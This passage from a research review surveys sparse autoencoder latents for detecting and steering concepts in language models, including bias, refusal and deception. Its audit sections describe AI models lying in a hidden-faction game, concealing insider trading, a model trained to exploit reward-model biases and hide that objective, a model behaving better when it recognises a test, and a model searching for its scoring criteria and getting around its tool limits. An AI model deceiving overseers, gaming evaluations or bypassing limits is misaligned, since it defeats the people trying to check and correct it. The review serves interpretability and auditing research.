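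Long and colleagues see such latents as a basis for future deception detectors. The contrast in activations is striking, but it doesn't show how many new lies a detector would catch or how often it would raise false alarms. The deceptive prompt also explicitly described the model as "a dishonest AI assistant", so the latents may respond to that instruction rather than to lying. There will be no such instruction to detect when an auditor is looking for a model that deceives on its own initiative.

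That auditor may also have very few confirmed lies to train on. Tyagi and Heimersheim simulated this with an honesty test on Llama 3.3 70B, training probes on between one and ten dishonest examples. Using all 340 honest examples, instead of only as many as there were dishonest ones, raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.055 on average. This may weaken the main practical argument against dense probes, which is that they need labelled lies.

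### Bias

A model can represent a speaker's nationality without this affecting its decisions, so a test for bias has to measure influence as well as presence. In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) measured both for two systems that grade spoken English. For attributes such as gender or first language, they trained a linear classifier on the activations and took its weights as the attribute's direction. They then compared this direction with the one that raises the predicted score fastest, using one minus the cosine of the angle between them. A value of 1 means no influence, and lower values mean that the attribute raises the score.

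They repeated the analysis with a classifier over all the latents of an SAE, then summed the decoder directions, weighted by the classifier's weights, to get a direction in the original space. The latents made attributes easier to separate. In one small layer of the text-based grader, classifiers on the original activations did no better than chance for several first languages, while classifiers on the SAE latents did better than chance. Some of the improvement may come from the classifier having more parameters, since it reads 80 latents instead of 20 activations.

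But the measured influence nearly vanished. In the same layer, the value for Dutch speakers rose from 0.52 to 0.92, so the cosine fell from 0.48 to 0.08. An auditor who used only the SAE would have seen almost no effect. In a 2,048-dimensional layer of the other grader, the value was 0.96 with either method. Labroo and colleagues explain that an SAE learns to reconstruct activations, which does not require preserving the direction that matters for the score. The value of 0.52 does not prove bias, since human examiners gave the Dutch speakers in the data higher marks, by 0.82 points on a six-point scale.

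Searching by label can also miss latents that affect bias. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), the five latents with the largest estimated effect on race and gender bias responded to formal, academic and technical language, so an auditor who searched the labels for words about race or gender would not have found them. Ablating such latents reduced bias by 6% to 34%.

### Discovering concepts and detecting them

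Peng and colleagues defend SAEs as tools for discovery and consider detection the wrong test of their value. In a detection task, the researcher names the concept at the start, whereas a discovery task is a search for an unknown concept, such as what makes people click on a headline or what influences a hiring model's decisions. Researchers can't train a dense probe until they have chosen a concept and labelled examples of it, but an SAE gives them a list of candidates.

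Missed cases also do less harm in discovery than in monitoring. Suppose a latent fires on only 40% of headlines about protests. A researcher may still notice that headlines that activate it get more clicks, and can then have a language model mark every headline about protests to check the pattern without the latent. A monitor built on the same latent would miss 60% of these headlines.

Smith and colleagues also found an accidental difference while preparing their harmful-intent data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, which probably helped the dense probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to find that AI-written texts in one data set tended to end in a full stop, while human texts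 more often ended in a space. They then reached the same conclusion without an SAE by running a dense probe over millions of tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. They already had labels for the two classes, though.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge two objections. Some researchers think the most important problems involve known concepts, in which case success at discovery would help little. Others think the division between discovery and detection is too sharp, since SAEs may yet become competitive at detection. An auditor might do both in sequence, using latents to discover an unexpected form of deception, then labelling examples and training a dense probe to detect it. This requires the dictionary to have a latent that responds to the new behaviour, and a rare form of deception could be missing altogether, as many London boroughs were from the largest dictionary for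 Claude 3 Sonnet.

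## Tests of steering with one latent

A latent that detects a concept well can still be a poor way to change behaviour. If clamping a deception latent doesn't alter how often a model lies, the rest of the concept may be in other latents. But the researcher may also have picked a latent that later layers hardly use, worked in the wrong layer, or steered too weakly or too strongly. These explanations are hard to tell apart when only one latent has been tested.

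### Scoring a steered answer

Many recent tests use AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that compares ways of steering. A researcher steers a model towards a concept while it answers an ordinary instruction, and a language model then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

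which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. A fluent answer that follows the instruction but contains only a trace of the concept scores 1.5. If the concept is missing it scores 0, and so does an answer that repeats one word forever. The score therefore falls when the push is too weak and also when it is too strong.

Steering with single SAE latents did badly in the first AxBench results, which *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) compares with its own. On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, single latents scored 0.19 in one layer and 0.14 in another, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

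### Latents that detect and latents that produce

Arad and colleagues attribute much of this failure to the choice of latents. Researchers usually choose a latent by looking at the texts that activate it, but a latent that responds to a concept may do little to make the model write about it.

To separate the two roles, they start from the logit lens, a method that multiplies a latent's decoder direction by the model's output weights to see which tokens the direction promotes. Let $\ell$ be the 20 tokens it promotes most, and let $T$ be the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly. The input score is the share of $T$ that also appears in $\ell$:

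$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

The output score requires an intervention. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the latent's activation by ten times the activation of the strongest latent on that prompt. They then find the token in $\ell$ that the model now ranks highest as its next word. If this token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, then

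$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}.$$

A latent scores highly if raising it makes one of its own tokens very likely. Computing this score takes one pass through the model per latent and no labelled examples.

One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strengths had no visible effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A latent in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. When steered with this latent at the right strength, the model wrote a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

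The pattern held for 6,800 randomly chosen latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The reverse was true in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few latents scored highly on both, and those that did often promoted associated words instead of the concept. Steering with a latent for "contact", for example, produced sentences full of "lenses".

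Without selection of latents, the steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the latent's list. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. Some of this gain is expected because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens. AxBench is a fairer test because its judge checks for a described concept.

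| Method, Gemma 2 9B chat model | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| One latent, first published result | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| One latent, rerun without selection | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| One latent, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, which is correct relative to the first published result. Selection improved on the score from their own rerun by only 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. They suggest that the rerun scored higher than the published result because it used different instructions or because the judge is unstable.

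Because AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, the threshold discards concepts along with latents. The filtered average therefore covers only concepts whose latent steers well, and it doesn't show that the others have a better latent elsewhere. Some of them may be spread over several latents. Arad and colleagues steered with one latent at a time and name the interaction between latents as an open problem. Their explanation accounts for a good part of the early failures, but concepts spread over several latents may account for some of the rest.

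The two scores are also hard to apply to deception, because both depend on a short list of typical words, which exists for hair but hardly for lying. A deception latent might change what a model does without making any word on its list more likely, and it would then get a low output score despite its effect.

### Steering that comes close to fine-tuning

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the labels instead. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it fired and found the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best matches in each forum. They also tuned the clamping strength separately for each latent, trying values from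 100 to 575. The original benchmark had used one strength for all latents.

For several forums, single latents in Gemma 2 9B then scored about as well as the published LoRA result, and well above the simple difference between average activations. The paper's subtitle accordingly states that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". Prompting still scored better overall, although the gap mostly closed on the concept rating alone. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of controlled damage and think it is mainly useful in research, for confirming that a label is right.

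Dropping the output score from the procedure reduced performance only modestly. So a latent that closely tracked a topic could usually produce it too, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp division between latents that detect and latents that produce. The results may differ because the two studies describe a latent's input differently. Arad and colleagues compared single tokens, while a latent that fires throughout a post about baseball is related more to the topic than to any particular word.

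The results show that many topics have a latent that can both detect and produce them. But the procedure favours single latents, because it starts from the latents and keeps the topics that fit them best. An auditor starts from a concept, such as deception, and can't switch to another one when no latent fits it.

### Interpretable dictionaries and useful ones

If people choose latents they can understand, it matters whether those latents steer well. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they used the standard method, in which a language model tests the latents' labels on new texts. To measure steering, they tested 100 latents from each SAE on AxBench, choosing the steering strength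 on five instructions and measuring the result on five others.

The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that for two SAEs picked at random, the more interpretable one was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was clearest among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, at 0.54, and was not distinguishable from zero among those with 160 or more.

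Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by an average of 53% compared with selecting by output score. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering score fell to about zero. Each data point is a whole SAE, so the study does not show whether a clearly labelled latent steers better than an obscure one in the same dictionary. It does suggest that a dictionary's interpretability score is a weak guide to its value for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen found that high sparsity made little difference, so the preference for sparse dictionaries may not hold generally.

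### What a correlation reveals about an intervention

Researchers commonly rank latents by how closely their activations follow a behaviour, then ablate or amplify the top ones. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such rankings do not, in general, determine what the intervention will do. Ordinary prompts only show how the model responds to the activations they produce. If two parts of the activation vector always rise and fall together on those prompts, the prompts cannot show what happens when only one part changes, which is the change that steering with one latent makes.

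In Guo and colleagues' simplest example, a concept is stored in two coordinates. The activation vector is $(X, X)$, and the model's output depends only on the second coordinate. A linear probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, which suggests that adding 1 to that coordinate will raise the output by 1, but doing so has no effect. A researcher who steered the first coordinate would conclude that it had nothing to do with the concept, although it represents the concept as well as the second one does. They note that feature splitting and absorption can spread a concept over several latents and make them depend on one another like this.

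The quantity they recommend instead is the intervention's attribution,

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\right],$$

where $H$ is the activation, $\Delta(H)$ the change that the intervention makes to it, and $\nabla F$ the sensitivity of the output to each part of $H$. One backward pass per prompt, the same computation that training uses, gives the sensitivities for all latents at once.

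The tests covered GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. When ablating a latent changed the answer's probability, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe's figure is worse than guessing because a prediction of zero counts as an error. In about a third of the selected cases on GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted practically no effect when there was one, mostly because it read only the last token and the latent fired on an earlier one.

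In one prompt about the language of Turkey, ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd-ranked one raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, but the overall results were similar. They looked for the latent with the largest steering effect in each of 28 combinations of model and task. Attribution ranked that latent first in 16 combinations, the original discovery score in 3, and the probe's coefficient in 1.

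Gradients predict the effect of steering a latent well when the change is small. The predictions remained accurate for changes as large as the latent's highest observed activation, but at five times that size they were wrong by more than half for most latents. Templeton and colleagues clamped their latents for sycophancy and secrecy at five times the maximum, where gradient predictions no longer hold, so the only reliable test at that strength is to steer the model and look at the output.

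### The price of amplifying refusal

Steering can also achieve its aim while making the model worse in other ways. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) amplified latents linked to refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The model became better at resisting jailbreaks, including multi-turn ones, but it also refused harmless requests more often and scored lower on factual recall and reasoning.

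The model refused none of the test questions, so refusals do not explain the damage to its performance. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the latents behind refusal may be more entangled with general abilities than previously assumed. Clamping the latent to a lower value reduces both the damage and the protection.

This looks like the poor selectivity that Mueller and colleagues measured for grammar and sentiment. Poor selectivity is a different problem from a concept being spread over several latents, although the two can occur together. Clamping any latent that far above its usual value may also lower test scores, in which case the loss would be weak evidence about refusal in particular.

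### Predicting side effects before steering

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to forecast such damage from statistics that require no steering, for 300 latents in each of four models. Duan steered gently, adding one unit of the decoder direction at the last token. One outcome was stability, which is high if steering changes the model's predictions in the same direction regardless of the text. The other was collateral spread, based on how many latents in a later layer changed by more than 0.05.

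If latents that fire together are also linked in the model's computation, co-activation should be a good predictor of how many later latents move. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers. The last row combines all the statistics except those for activation strength.

| Predictor | GPT-2 small | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-activation | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
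| Geometry of encoder and decoder directions | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Direct effect on output tokens | 0.06 | 0.59 | −0.04 |
| Combined | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 |

Co-activation was a weak predictor of side effects in all three models. Duan's metrics only measure how widely a latent fires with others, so the result doesn't show whether the side effects fall on the particular latents that usually fire with it. No other single predictor did well in all three models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the combined prediction reached 0.63.

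Duan then used the predictions to choose latents and steered with those latents on new texts. In GPT-2, the latents predicted to be clean were more stable than those predicted to be messy (0.61 against 0.54) and moved fewer later latents for the same effect (3.5 against 4.0). In Llama, only the spread to later latents improved. In Pythia, only stability improved, and in Gemma, the spread improved very slightly. The groups had 25 to 32 latents each. The predictions are useful for ranking candidates but too imprecise to certify that a given latent is safe to amplify.

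In GPT-2, the best single predictor of spread was crowding, which means that other latents have directions close to that of the steered latent. Latents that share a concept often lie close together, so some of the changes Duan counts as collateral may be intended effects on other latents for the same concept. Checking this would require examining what the affected latents represent instead of counting them.

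### Social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early systematic test of steering on social bias. It followed the Golden Gate Bridge demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet, which had raised hopes that turning latents up and down would be a practical way to control a model. According to *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, a summary of the study on DAIR.AI's education site, Anthropic steered 29 latents related to social biases. Steering sometimes had effects outside its target. One latent, for neutrality, reduced bias on nine social dimensions without making the text worse.

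The appendix to *Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives sample outputs for a latent labelled "Gender bias awareness". Without steering, Claude's suggested completions of a sentence about a nurse included both "she" and "he". Amplifying the latent pushes the sentence towards female pronouns, as Templeton and colleagues had already found. This is more stereotyping, where the label would lead one to expect less. A latent for discussions of bias presumably also carries the stereotypes mentioned in them.

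The neutrality latent is a good example of a single latent being enough for a practical purpose, even though it is very unlikely to store all nine kinds of bias. It may work by making the model less likely to commit to an answer, which would lower the bias score without removing the stereotyped associations. That would be satisfactory for a chatbot, but an auditor would learn little from the lower score about whether the model still has those associations.

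Later researchers have also steered social bias with directions computed from the full activations. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) extract one direction for gender without labelled data and adjust the activation's projection on it. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues compute eight directions, each for one kind of bias, such as age, gender or race. They compute them from part of BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. Steering with these directions improved scores by 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second test and 1% on a third, StereoSet. The small gain on StereoSet suggests that a direction computed from the full activations can also miss part of a bias, or that the tests measure different things under the name "bias".

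Reward models, which score answers during the training of chatbots, can favour a particular format regardless of content. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a method that uses SAE latents to counter this bias. The method writes the same answer in different formats, finds the latents that respond to the difference, and suppresses them when the reward model is in use. Comparing paired answers lets researchers look for all the latents involved instead of trusting one label.

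### Deception after repeated ablation

An ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret because other latents may compensate for the removed one. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* that some latents become active only after others are removed.

In *Cyclic Ablation*, Kapelko (2025) tested whether deception in DistilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter model, would survive repeated removal. The data were 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements written by GPT-4. Kapelko trained SAEs on two layers and calculated a deception score for each latent by dividing its highest activation on the false statements by its average activation on the true ones. In each cycle, Kapelko removed up to 50 of the highest-scoring latents, trained the model for five rounds on the false statements alone, and measured the score again.

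The score fell sharply after every ablation but recovered during the training that followed, often to a higher level than before. It showed no lasting decline after ten cycles. The model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed and closely tied to the model's general abilities.

The experiment is weak evidence for this. Training on a thousand false statements would probably teach any model to produce them, even one with no spread representation of deception, so the recovery may be new learning. Perplexity rose mainly during this training and could have risen without any ablation. Kapelko did not ablate random latents for comparison and mentions this as a limitation. The score compares a maximum with an average, so one unusual sentence can put a latent at the top of the list. It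 also measures activations rather than how often the model says something false. Deception here means giving a false answer when the prompt asks for one, which involves no intention to mislead.

When Kapelko first tried to block the same latents throughout, perplexity jumped to 120 after one round of training, because the model's activations had changed and the old dictionary no longer fitted them. A latent chosen before fine-tuning may not represent the same concept afterwards.

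### Controls for latent, layer and strength

A researcher has to rule out simpler explanations before concluding that steering with one latent failed because the concept is spread over several. Steering with a dense direction, such as the difference between average activations with and without the concept, is a useful comparison because that direction doesn't depend on how the SAE divided the concept.

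| Possible cause of the failure | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong strength | Try a range of strengths for each latent, and test the best one on new prompts | The same latent works at another strength |
| Wrong layer | Steer with a dense direction in several layers | The direction works only in other layers |
| Wrong latent | Rank all latents in the layer by their estimated effect on the output, and steer with the top few | A different single latent works |
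| Spread concept | Compare the best single latent with a dense direction in the same layer | The direction works and no single latent does |

The last result could also mean that the SAE failed to capture the concept at all. To check, one can remove the dense direction from the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ while leaving the error $e$ unchanged, then remove it from $e$ while leaving $\hat{x}$ unchanged. If only the first removal changes the behaviour, the latents jointly represent the concept. If only the second does, the relevant information is in the error, and no choice of latents would have helped.

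When interpreting an ablation, it helps to sort the prompts by whether the latent was active before it was ablated. Suppose a model gives false answers to 100 prompts, and still does so on 40 of them after the ablation. If the latent was inactive on all 40, the ablation had nothing to remove there, as happens when absorption or splitting has moved the concept to another latent. If it was active on most of them, either the model doesn't rely on this latent in those cases or other latents are sufficient without it. If other latents are sufficient, ablating related latents as well should have more effect than ablating the same number of unrelated ones.

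Each of these tests also needs a control that repeats the intervention with random latents, scaled to move the activation vector the same distance. A large enough change to the activations, in any direction, will disrupt a model, which may then stop lying, stop refusing or do worse at arithmetic for reasons unrelated to the chosen concept. Researchers should therefore count only the difference between the test and the control as the effect of the concept.

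## Reports from audits for deception and misalignment

Auditors who suspect a real model of deception rarely have labelled lies, dense directions and matched random latents that they could use to rule out other explanations. Their reports are closer to real use than benchmarks are, but most cover one or two models, and nobody knows what a perfect audit would have found. Like case reports in medicine, they can reveal a failure without showing how common it is.

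### A lying game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game with secret factions to elicit lies that nobody could dispute. They wrote a transcript of the first five rounds, and the model enters in round six as the hidden leader of the smaller faction. Other players ask which side it is on, and it will probably lose if it tells the truth. A rule forbids lying, but nobody enforces it. All 38 models lied at least once, although most had few trials and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10.

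The researchers then searched the labels of a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 with words such as "deception" and "dishonesty". Four of the latents they found did not activate during most of the lies. These were labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only a latent for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. The four also did not activate on selected examples from an earlier study, in which a model acting as a stockbroker hid its insider trading from its managers.

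The steering tests used Llama 3.3 70B and a dashboard from Goodfire, an interpretability company, on which −1 suppresses a latent completely and +1 raises it to its maximum. The factions were now snails and slugs, to keep politics out. The tests covered over 100 latents, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". The model led the slugs but kept claiming to be a snail. Turning down latents for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so the dashboard worked for at least some concepts.

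There were three exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the text. Raising a latent for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced confessions of guilt that resembled public apologies. Raising a latent for people who fall for tricks could make the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly.

### What the silent latents could mean

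DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that either the automatic labels are inadequate or strategic deception comes from distributed computations that single latents don't reveal. A concept spread over several latents would explain why steering single latents never prevented the lie and why suppressing three sometimes did. But suppressing three may have prevented the lie only because the model could no longer write a coherent speech. Suppressing three random latents equally strongly would have shown whether the choice of latents mattered. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that latents for strategic deception may be closely tied to the model's ability to play the game at all.

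Wrong or misleading labels would explain the latents' failure to activate equally well. A latent labelled "falsehoods in political speech" may respond to articles about lying politicians rather than to a statement like "I am a Liberal". It is easier to find a latent for bananas, because a text about bananas nearly always mentions them.

The dictionary for Gemma had only about 16,000 latents, so it may also lack a suitable one.

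Role-play is a fourth possibility. The prompt tells the model to play "ruthlessly to win" and gives it a character whose task is to stay hidden, so the model may represent its speech as a good move in a game rather than as deceit. The secrecy latent may then respond to the secret roles in the rules. A simple control would run the same game with the model in the larger faction, where "I am a Liberal" is true. If the secrecy latent fired just as strongly there, its firing would not be evidence of lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues list more control conditions as future work and accept that their instruction to win rules out conclusions about spontaneous deception.

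The study can't separate these four explanations. It recorded the silent latents in Gemma but did the steering in Llama, so it doesn't show whether the latents in Llama were active before steering, and so whether there was anything to suppress. A dense probe trained on true and false speeches from the game could have shown whether the activations distinguished them at all.

### The contrast with insider trading

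DeLeeuw and colleagues report more success with 149 prompts that invite a model to trade on inside information. They sorted a Llama 70B model's answers by whether it made a trade, found one but didn't make it, or refused. They compared average latent activations for the trades and the refusals, using dictionaries for Llama 8B and 70B models, and kept the latents that differed most. In two-dimensional plots of all the activations, trades and refusals formed visibly separate clusters.

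They take this as a sign that aggregate activations are informative where labelled latents fail. But the two experiments differ in how they chose latents, as well as in how many they used. In the game they chose latents by label, while in the trading task they chose them by their activations on the same answers they wanted to separate. The trading task also tests whether a model breaks a rule, which it can do without lying.

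The latents that separated the answers best in the smaller model have labels such as "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns". An answer that places an order contains a quantity and a trade, so these latents may respond to the form of the order. The prompts also varied in wording, and some wordings may have led to more trades than others. Without a measure of accuracy on new prompts, the clusters don't show that many latents would detect insider trading, let alone deception, better than a single latent would.

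### Choosing latents by their effect

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI chose latents by estimating how much each had contributed to answers that showed a bad behaviour, ignoring the latents' labels. Their first model had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned in other ways too. They collected 35 pairs, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt.

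The direct way to measure a latent's contribution is to replace the amount of its direction in the activations with the average amount over many prompts, and see how much less likely the answer becomes. For a dictionary of two million latents, this would take too long, so they used attribution, a gradient-based estimate like the one that Guo and colleagues recommend. Let $x_t$ be the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{x}$ the average activation, $d_i$ the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $g_t$ the gradient, which gives the change in the answer's loss per unit change in each part of $x_t$. The attribution is

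$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\bigl((x_t-\bar{x})\cdot d_i\bigr).$$

Suppose that moving one unit along $d_i$ lowers the loss of the misaligned answer by 0.2, and that the prompt contains 3 units of that direction, compared with an average of 1. The attribution is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so resetting the direction to its average would raise the loss by about 0.4. If the attribution for the acceptable answer is −0.1, the difference between the two attributions is 0.5. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged such differences over tokens and pairs and kept the 100 latents with the largest values. Each attribution is a first-order estimate, which treats the gradient as constant.

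The formula depends on how much of each latent's direction is in the activation and doesn't use the encoder. A general latent that doesn't fire because of feature absorption can therefore still get a high attribution if its direction is present and affects the answer. But latents with similar directions will also get similar scores, so 100 high-scoring latents are not necessarily 100 separate parts of the behaviour.

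To check the estimates, the researchers suppressed each latent in the misaligned model, amplified it in a separate, well-behaved model, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. They did the same with the 100 latents whose average activation differed most between the two models. The attribution list contained more latents that changed the behaviour than this second list, and the average change was larger. Unlike DeLeeuw and colleagues, they also plotted the typical range of effects from random latents.

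A second study used 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same latent, which the researchers call the "provocative" latent, had the highest attribution in both studies. Amplifying it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent on either list. It promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and fires most strongly on long political arguments.

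This is the best evidence from an audit that one latent can produce a harmful behaviour on its own. An auditor searching labels for bad medical advice or flattery would be unlikely to have chosen it. However, many other latents on the lists also steered the models towards or away from the behaviour, including ones that promote "fraudulent", "hypocrisy" and "hacker". The 53% also does not show that suppressing the provocative latent alone would fix the misaligned model. With the latent amplified, the model wrote aggressive and often violent text, which a grader would probably call misaligned whether or not it resembled the original bad answers.

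The method requires examples of the behaviour, and an auditor looking for unknown problems doesn't have any. But an auditor could apply it to the lying game if a model sometimes lied and sometimes confessed on the same prompt.

### A model trained to hide its objective

Researchers can also train a secret into a model and test whether auditors find it. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a model that exploits supposed biases of reward models and conceals doing so, and four teams investigated it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases, then trained it to exploit those biases in its answers. Finally, they trained it to resist questions about its motives, after which it almost never confessed.

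Sheshadri and colleagues used a public SAE that was not trained on the invented documents, unlike the one the interpretability team had in the original audit. They summed each latent's activation at the token that marks the start of the model's turn, over all the prompts used for training, and examined the 20 latents with the highest totals. One fired whenever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding a country's population in brackets, using needless decimals, recommending films or urging people to vote. It also fired on the invented documents.

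A single latent thus connected behaviours that look unrelated, which is what an auditor would hope for. But in the original Llama model, it fires mainly on chemistry and other technical content, and also on text about machine learning. A label based on those texts would have given an auditor little reason to look at it. Sheshadri and colleagues knew the secret when they examined the latent, and they are unsure whether finding the latent would have helped a team that didn't know the secret.

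Hoffend's *When Are Concealment Features Learned?* follows up an analysis of 3,573 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair conceals the objective and the other confesses it. After correction for multiple comparisons, 43 of the 65,536 latents in the same public dictionary were more active on the concealing answers.

The 43 latents that differ are not necessarily parts of a single concept of concealment, because concealing and confessing answers also differ in style. Hoffend describes one latent as tracking praise for the user's question and another as tracking stock phrases in which an AI describes itself. With so many pairs, even tiny differences pass the test. A latent whose average differs by 0.12 standard deviations would pass, but its AUC as a detector would be only 0.53 if its activations were normally distributed.

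Hoffend then compared four latents across the three training stages. The table gives the average activation on concealing answers minus that on confessing ones.

| Latent | After the documents | After learning to exploit biases | After learning to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the question | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| Stock self-description | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| Latent 33404 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
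| Latent 57634 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

If these differences are reliable, an auditor who chose latent 33404 after the first stage would have lost most of the signal at the next stage. Hoffend concludes that training a model to withstand questioning may create new patterns that detectors tuned to older patterns miss.

The models were reading finished answers in this test, so the latents may reflect how a model represents evasive text rather than what happens when it conceals something itself. The pairs also appear to be the ones used to train the final model to conceal, and if so, some change at that stage was to be expected. Hoffend names two further weaknesses: the test treated paired answers as independent, and the SAE received one average activation per answer instead of one per token.

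### Latents in system cards

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's testing, describes what the company believes to be the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. Researchers compared an early version of the model with the final one and ranked latents by how much their average activation had risen. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, several of the top ten latents were for fake or fictional content. This suggested that the model had become more aware of being tested, which might make it behave better in tests than in real use.

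The researchers chose ten latents related to evaluation awareness, along with four dense directions computed from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing an ordinary conversation. They steered against each of the 14 separately. Without steering, Claude mentioned being tested over 80% of the time on 100 tempting scenarios and never misbehaved. Steering against any of the 14 made it mention testing less often. Misbehaviour stayed at zero for some and rose to between 1% and 5% for most of the others, with a maximum of 8–9%. Steering with ten random latents produced no misbehaviour.

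In longer simulated conversations, a single latent for fake or suspicious content and a dense direction were the two directions that clearly increased several kinds of bad behaviour. One latent was therefore enough to change Claude's behaviour, although the ten latents differed greatly in their effects. Anthropic suspects that evaluation awareness has many dimensions, only some of which affect behaviour.

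If so, steering against one latent at a time may understate the influence of awareness, because the others can still signal a test. Anthropic notes that even under the most effective of these interventions, Claude misbehaved no more than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11% of the scenarios. This comparison would be more reassuring if it included steering against several latents together. The researchers did add up the activations of four latents to predict behaviour from one attempt to the next, but the sum distinguished good from bad behaviour only slightly better than chance.

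Anthropic also found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that changed during training, but warned that this did not rule out strategic deception. Ranking latents individually can miss a concept spread over many of them. If 20 deception latents each rose by 0.05 while ten unrelated latents each rose by 0.4, the deception latents would have risen by 1.0 in total, but none would rank in the top ten.

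Anthropic (2026) monitored many latents while training Claude Mythos Preview. An automated system used contrasting pairs of texts to find latents for a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. Researchers regularly sampled transcripts and flagged those on which a latent's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. They flagged one transcript because of a latent for strategic manipulation. In it, the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on. In another transcript, a latent for stealthy investigation and one for bypassing security fired as the model found a way around the limits of its tools.

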